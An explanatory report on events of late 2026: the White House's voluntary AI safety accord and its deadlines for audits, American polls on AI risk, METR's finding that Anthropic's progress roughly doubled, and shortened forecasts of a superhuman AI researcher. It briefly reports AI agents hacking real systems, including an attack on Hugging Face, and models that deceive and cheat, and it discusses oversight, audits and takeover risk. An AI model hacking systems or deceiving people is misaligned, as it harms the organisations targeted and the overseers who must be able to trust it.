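On 13 September, the day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a warning that AI endangered China's national security and that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their hacking abilities. His warning is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China would put nothing in AI's way, but it does not show that Beijing wanted to slow down. Chen called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", and the danger he described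 came largely from American models. Still, the two governments agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI.

Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reported that Europe and China were both calling for guardrails while Trump dismissed the danger. Europe's position was different from that of the US because the EU already had a binding AI Act and was home to few of the companies that a slowdown would hurt. A French diplomatic source said the UN Security Council would meet to discuss AI, and King Charles III planned to host leading AI companies in Scotland. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments and companies to act urgently on "unprecedented risks". None of these statements endorsed Coxon's date, so they show alarm about AI but not belief in a short timeline.

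### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. He called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

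The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as the designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

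"Super Intelligence" in the accord's title is the administration's name for all AI, including the models people use today. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say "Super Intelligence"...* that an order Trump signed the same day told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Readers who know the forecasts could therefore misread the title as a sign that the White House expects machines that far surpass people.

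At the start of October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael is one of its vice chairs. On 3 December its members met the six companies and set the following dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
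|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The Reuters report on the meeting, published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

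A company could meet all the December deadlines before any outsider has examined its models, because the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish. An audit's value also depends on how much access the auditor gets. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate. The last commitment in the table is only an aim. Missing a date would not break any law, but the company would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may matter to firms that want government contracts or permits for data centres.

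### Why the White House acted

Nothing in the record suggests that Trump signed the accord because he had come to believe the forecast. He had repeated the word "hoax" eight days earlier, and on the day of the signing Vance said that machines were not going to take over. Michael's part in setting the deadlines does not show a change of mind either, because he had already recommended cooperation within the industry and with the government in September, and the accord involves both.

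The security incidents best explain the accord's content. Its promise about hacking almost exactly matches what the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had done, and Reuters reported that the administration was facing growing scrutiny because of the incidents. An official can take such incidents seriously and still think talk of extinction is absurd. The administration had also worried about AI's abilities before Coxon wrote anything. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that it considered checking the most advanced models before release. It planned a 90-day review, but Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI.

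But the companies had disclosed the hacks in July, and the White House did not produce an accord until late September. By then Coxon's post had spread, Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Data centres had become a problem for Republican candidates. The forecast therefore probably hastened the accord by alarming voters and executives, whom Trump could respond to without taking the danger seriously himself.

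Some evidence suggests that the White House also wanted to head off legislation. Sanders and Casar had unveiled their bill six days before the signing, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI took place the day after it. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that preventing overregulation was part of the new task force's purpose. That is close to a stated motive, though for the task force rather than the accord. The accord does mention possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the commitments legal force. But mentioning future laws does not commit the administration to anything, and could even persuade members of Congress to wait.

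The accord's form fits with opposition to regulation, since the White House chose promises over rules in September, as it had chosen a weaker review in June. It is harder to say whether the promises have kept Congress from passing a law, because Congress had not passed one before the accord either. The task force has 120 days, until about the end of January 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If it recommends making the audits compulsory, it will seem much less likely that the accord was meant as a substitute for legislation.

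## What opinion polls showed in autumn 2026

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, pollsters found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and worried that it could threaten human survival. There is much less evidence that most of them expected that threat soon, or that the warning had changed many minds. In the November midterms, voters approved nearly every measure to restrict data centres, but many opponents were concerned about electricity bills and water.

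### Whether people expect it soon

The headline findings of the autumn polls do not include the year in which people expect AGI or superintelligence, which would be the most direct test of belief in a short timeline. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that a majority believed someone would develop superhuman AI, but people who believe that could expect it in 2028 or in 2100.

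YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, asked Americans how capable AI would be "a decade from now" compared with people who do various things professionally. For creating software, 44% expected AI to be better than the professionals, 20% about equal and 19% worse. For diagnosing medical conditions, 32% expected it to be better and 32% worse. Only 11% thought AI would be much better than professionals at conducting scientific research. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should give that answer about 2035, so probably no more than about one in nine Americans held that view in 2025.

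AI has improved a great deal since then, and people have noticed some of it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. But Gallup found that Americans in 2026 still rated AI as worse than people at every task it had also asked about in 2023, including driving a car and giving financial advice. The share who thought so had fallen by only six or seven points on those two tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public's median date for one milestone was nine years later than the superforecasters', which also suggests that most people's timelines are long.

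### What the September polls asked

Politico published its poll of more than 2,000 adults on 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could wipe everyone out. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or zero. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt, which was the most common criticism of Coxon and his colleagues.

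Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were hopeful about what AI could do for science.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which Coxon had mainly warned about.

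The poll also tested Trump's argument about winning the AI race. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (Civita, 2026) reports that 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% thought the reverse.

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. The poll, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said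 this of competing with China.

### Concern, a slower pace and a near date

None of these results shows that Americans believe Coxon's forecast. Quinnipiac asked about "future" systems and what they "could potentially" do. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of disaster in 2080 and someone who expects to die in 2029 could both truthfully answer that they are somewhat concerned. Politico didn't attach a number to "moderate" either.

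Not everyone who is concerned about AI wants it to slow down. In Politico's poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk to humanity but only 48% wanted to pause development, so at least one respondent in six saw the risk and did not support a pause. Some people favour restraint for reasons other than human survival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This was 13 points more than the share who were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of respondents had some other reason.

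In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, interviews with three people suggest what those reasons might be. None of the three mentioned a year. A truck driver in rural Minnesota mentioned the film *Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would run on Interstate 35 day and night and take his job. A science teacher in Utah worried most about children. A retirement-age Republican in New Mexico thought people would come to rely on AI too much and grow lazy, though the speed of development didn't really bother her.

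### How the alternative changes the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards. The margin of error was 4.2 points.

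A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that nearly two-thirds of voters want to ban more powerful AI or that only a fifth do. Most people who chose the ban in the first case seem to have wanted some rules, and the ban was the only rule on offer. The institute favours standards, so it had an interest in the second result, and it described the standards attractively, as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. But a drop of 42 points is far too large to be sampling error.

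The September polls varied in much the same way. A survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by the polling firm Data for Progress found that more than two-thirds supported the plan by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The table compares this survey with the others.

| Poll | What people could choose | Share for a ban, pause or stop |
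|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Data for Progress, September | For or against the Sanders-Casar plan | More than two-thirds |
| Politico, September | Pause now or keep building for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Four options, including slowing down | 30% |

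In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of that 47% might have told Data for Progress that they supported a pause, since its plan promised guardrails and they would have had no milder option. The polls show agreement on some kind of restraint, but a politician who cites one of them as support for a particular bill is probably claiming too much.

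The way a poll selects respondents can affect its results as much as the question does. Ortutay and Sanders report that in an AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60. The AI Policy Institute found almost the opposite pattern, with 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The polls differed in both their questions and their samples. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while the institute used online panels that people sign up for, which tend to be least reliable for young adults.

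### Before and after the warnings

Measuring whether the September warnings changed opinion requires the same pollster to ask the same question before and after them. AP-NORC published no earlier result for its question about speed, so its 64% cannot be used to measure a change.

Comparing AP-NORC's result with an earlier Pew Research Center poll does not reliably show whether concern about the pace of AI changed. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63% for February, which suggests no change. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and about 65% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, which suggests that concern fell by about ten points over the summer.

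Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. The March poll sampled 1,397 adults, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. If the September sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls is at least 3.7 points, so the 2-point fall could easily be due to chance.

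The large rise in pessimism therefore came before Coxon's post, and before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The September warnings could still have had an effect that doesn't show up in answers to this question. Two polls of that size would often fail to detect a rise of 3 or 4 points. The question is also about daily life, and someone who now fears extinction from AI may still find it useful for everyday tasks.

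Some evidence suggests that other kinds of concern rose. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, when the warnings were still in the news. AI agents had also hacked real companies since the spring, so even a clear rise between spring and autumn would not show how much was due to Coxon. Menon and Zhang's experiment, which could separate the effect of a forecast from the effects of surrounding events, found only a modest effect on worry.

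The gap between the parties may have changed more than overall opinion. Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI development, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Their answers differed much more in late September.

| Poll and view | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June: AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
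| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June: the most powerful AI needs an off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Politico, published 16 September: at least a moderate risk to humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September: AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September: AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The two widest gaps come from polls taken after 14 September, when Trump called the danger a hoax. Voters often follow their party's leader on subjects they haven't thought much about, so he may have persuaded some Republicans to worry less. The table is not proof of this, because the polls asked different questions and almost everyone likes the idea of an off switch. Any such effect was limited, since more than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

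### Other surveys and other countries

Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found that Americans had more negative than positive views of AI in every one. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that in an Ipsos poll early in the year, 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous.

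Americans' views on AI are not typical of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Forecasts of superintelligence circulate in all these regions, so exposure to them is probably not the main reason for the difference. In Britain, where people saw much the same news as Americans in September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in the week of the warnings.

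### From concern to votes

Voters had few ways to express a view about superintelligence on 3 November, but many could vote on data centres. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data-centre development. Senator Sanders called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress.

Opposition to AI data centres was at least partly about their local effects. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed them in their area, nearly half of them strongly. Quinnipiac had found 65% opposed in March, and had also asked why. Texas Scorecard reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Neither complaint depends on AI improving, and both would also apply to data centres that aren't used for AI.

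Concerns about bills and water do not seem to explain all of the opposition to data centres. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was instead data centres with guardrails on their AI, including safety requirements, protections against extreme risks and retraining for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%. None of those guardrails would lower anyone's electricity bill, so some people must have objected to the AI itself or to the companies running it. Some may just have preferred whichever option sounded like a compromise.

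The 46 victories are also weaker evidence about the whole country than they seem. Campaigners usually put a measure on the ballot where they think they can win, and they judge that largely by local anger. A county that turns away a data centre may not slow AI down either, since the company can build in the next county.

Fear of AI would be less likely to decide a contest between candidates, because voters saw little difference between the parties on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. Trump was more vulnerable, since 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, but he was not on the ballot.

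Polls that bring up AI cannot show how it ranks against prices, health care or immigration. A majority can think AI is moving too fast while very few choose a candidate because of it. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem is a better guide to AI's ranking because it names no subject, and *AI 2027* based its 4% prediction on that question.

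## METR's November 2026 report and the return of the 2027 date

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speedup. METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented, but the company removed most of the best evidence before publication. Within a week of the report, the AI Futures Project, which had moved its dates later during 2025, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

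### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave the evaluators free use of its models, which they mostly used to analyse data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

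METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast these scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR's overall judgement was that progress was "around twice" as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

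The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that last difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The result also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

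METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025. METR's estimate of the pace applies only to well-specified tasks in which someone can check the answer, which excludes deciding what is worth researching.

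### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

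That reason is believable, since a competitor could use a good description of how AI speeds up research. But the redactions leave readers with little besides the benchmark index. They cannot check the analysis of what might stop the acceleration, or the 80% figure, since Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not have convinced everyone.

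Anthropic also had a financial interest in the report. Two weeks later it listed its shares, in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as the largest initial public offering on record. A finding that the company's research is accelerating may appeal to investors, but it also invites regulation, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic would have wanted the report to reach it.

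METR's past work gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside the November assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

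*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without an outside evaluator, the public would not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private.

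### From a doubling to a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project published its new dates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from other factors and estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough calculation from METR's index gives about the same figure. The index was rising 90% faster than before, and if AI accounts for 80% of that speedup, AI alone made progress 72% faster.

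They then compared this figure with their earlier forecasts. It put the real world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* and far ahead of their own model's latest forecast, made less than three months before. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

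Finally, they used several methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
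| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The team's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The full model simulates many futures under different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched their estimate, then looked at when those runs reached the milestone. They got a later date when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because this meant AI's contribution had grown less steeply than in most of the runs that matched the November estimate alone.

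This is a normal way to learn from new evidence if the model is sound and events have taken an unlikely path. But when a model assigns less than a 4% chance to what happens, the model may be wrong, and then the few runs that match events are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model and reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods provide a check, but several depend on Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be.

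Everyone on the team who gave a forecast now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had told the Senate there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

These dates depend heavily on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3, AI's 80% share of it comes to a speed-up of only 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, who had defended *AI 2027* against Steve Newman, had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The bottom of METR's plausible range therefore gave people little reason to change their dates. If the true figure is 3, AI's share comes to 2.6, and even February 2027 might not be too early. Lifland and colleagues said they had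 published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusion.

### Cotra's extrapolation and its condition

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after the report, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argued that doubling the pace of progress requires making researchers far more than twice as fast.

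Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose each had contributed one unit a year. For total progress to double from two units a year to four while computing power grows as before, methods would have to contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast. If methods had originally contributed more than computing power, the factor would be closer to two and a half. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

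Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of work. To make discoveries two to three times as fast, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months they might need to do about ten times as much. She compared this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

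The match with the staff's reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR had warned in May that people find it difficult to answer such surveys accurately. The required figure also depends on the assumption about chips. If chips counted for twice as much as researchers' work, the figure would be the cube of two to three, or 8 to 27, before any allowance for harder ideas.

Cotra concluded that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up research and so producing the next model sooner. Compounding is harder to sustain because each new idea takes more work to find than the last. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether the acceleration is likely to compound.

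### Researchers who moved and researchers who didn't

Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, whose September warning had given no date, made the most alarming forecast. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026) published on 16 November, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence midway through an intelligence explosion, and companies that saw their own models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised his view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

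Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who conducted the interview, had argued for a year and a half that AI models' inability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. He now expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responded to a reader called Jim, who had asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI, because Jim did and was not seeing anything of the kind. Patel still thought it "totally wrong" to suppose that today's models could automate all office work. Jim's experience is decent evidence about offices but weaker evidence about AI research, where results are easier to check and staff use models that the public does not have. Influenced by Christiano, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that enormous changes might come within months instead of years.

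Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but worried that people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He argued that a good plan must work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and survive if they don't. He also wondered why the report had surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. But people had a reason to wait for METR, because an outside evaluator is better evidence than a company preparing to sell shares.

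The AI researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. For 2027, he expected AI that could beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Yet neither man thought their probabilities were very far apart. Both thought that even a one-in-five chance called for a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty.

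### What newspapers led with

The Associated Press covered the report on the day it came out. ABC News titled its story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), and Scripps News titled its version *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Both headlines contrasted the company's speed with its chief executive's appeals for restraint. A reader who saw only the headline would have learned that Anthropic was not doing what Amodei recommended, but not that anyone had used its speed to forecast a date.

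Two weeks later the trade publication Defense One led with the date. The headline of Croxton (2026) began *'I was seriously wrong'* and said that experts expected superintelligent AI "as soon as next year". The summary mentioned a "runaway loop". Military readers may care more about when a capability arrives than about a company's consistency, but the delay could explain the difference in coverage just as well. On 5 November journalists had only a measurement to report. By 19 November the AI Futures Project and Christiano had based forecasts on it, and experts were admitting a mistake, which makes a good headline.

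The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let members read the evidence that the public could not. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. Representative Greg Casar called that month for a ban on recursive self-improvement, but this was not necessarily a response to METR's report, since he had already introduced a broader ban in September.

### Amodei's case for pacing

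Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He took the word "pacing" from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement, which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures.

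He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones might behave. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, and he believed that another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

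Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026) accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what a law might contain. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and submit to testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of AI research done by AI and of development at the frontier. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. As a first step towards the speed limit, he wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait.

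He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

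### How much time the delay buys

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

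The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than the one planned for November. Those methods could make up for nearly all of the lost time.

The 14-day wait may gain more time than the other concession, even though it looks smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI improves once it automates research. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped for, because researchers keep working with the previous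 AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

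Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious about a treaty. He thought making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, so a purely domestic slowdown could not be enough. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought America should resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's answer depends on safety research needing only a little more time, since 37 days might help if researchers are close to a solution but would make almost no difference if they need a decade.

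### Whether METR's report led to the delay

The timing suggests a connection between METR's report and Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run. The run was planned for the month in which METR published, and Ortutay noted that the announcement came just weeks after the report. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. His statement doesn't rule out METR's influence, because the report was not itself a safety or security incident.

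But Anthropic can't have learned much about its own speed from METR. The figures came from the company, whose private estimate in August was already close to two, and Amodei had named the acceleration as his first concern in September. But METR, an outsider, published the figure while Amodei was calling for restraint, so critics could contrast it with his statements. The report may therefore have made a delay more attractive to Anthropic, or made the company keener to announce one, even if its managers had already been considering it.

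Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, whereas technology shares had slipped in September after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for restraint. Investors may have welcomed the caution or judged a six-week delay too short to matter.

Amodei wrote only that the company had decided "recently". If its managers chose January before they saw METR's conclusions, the report cannot have caused that choice. Internal documents could show when they chose, and Congress could obtain them with a subpoena of the kind Piper proposed.
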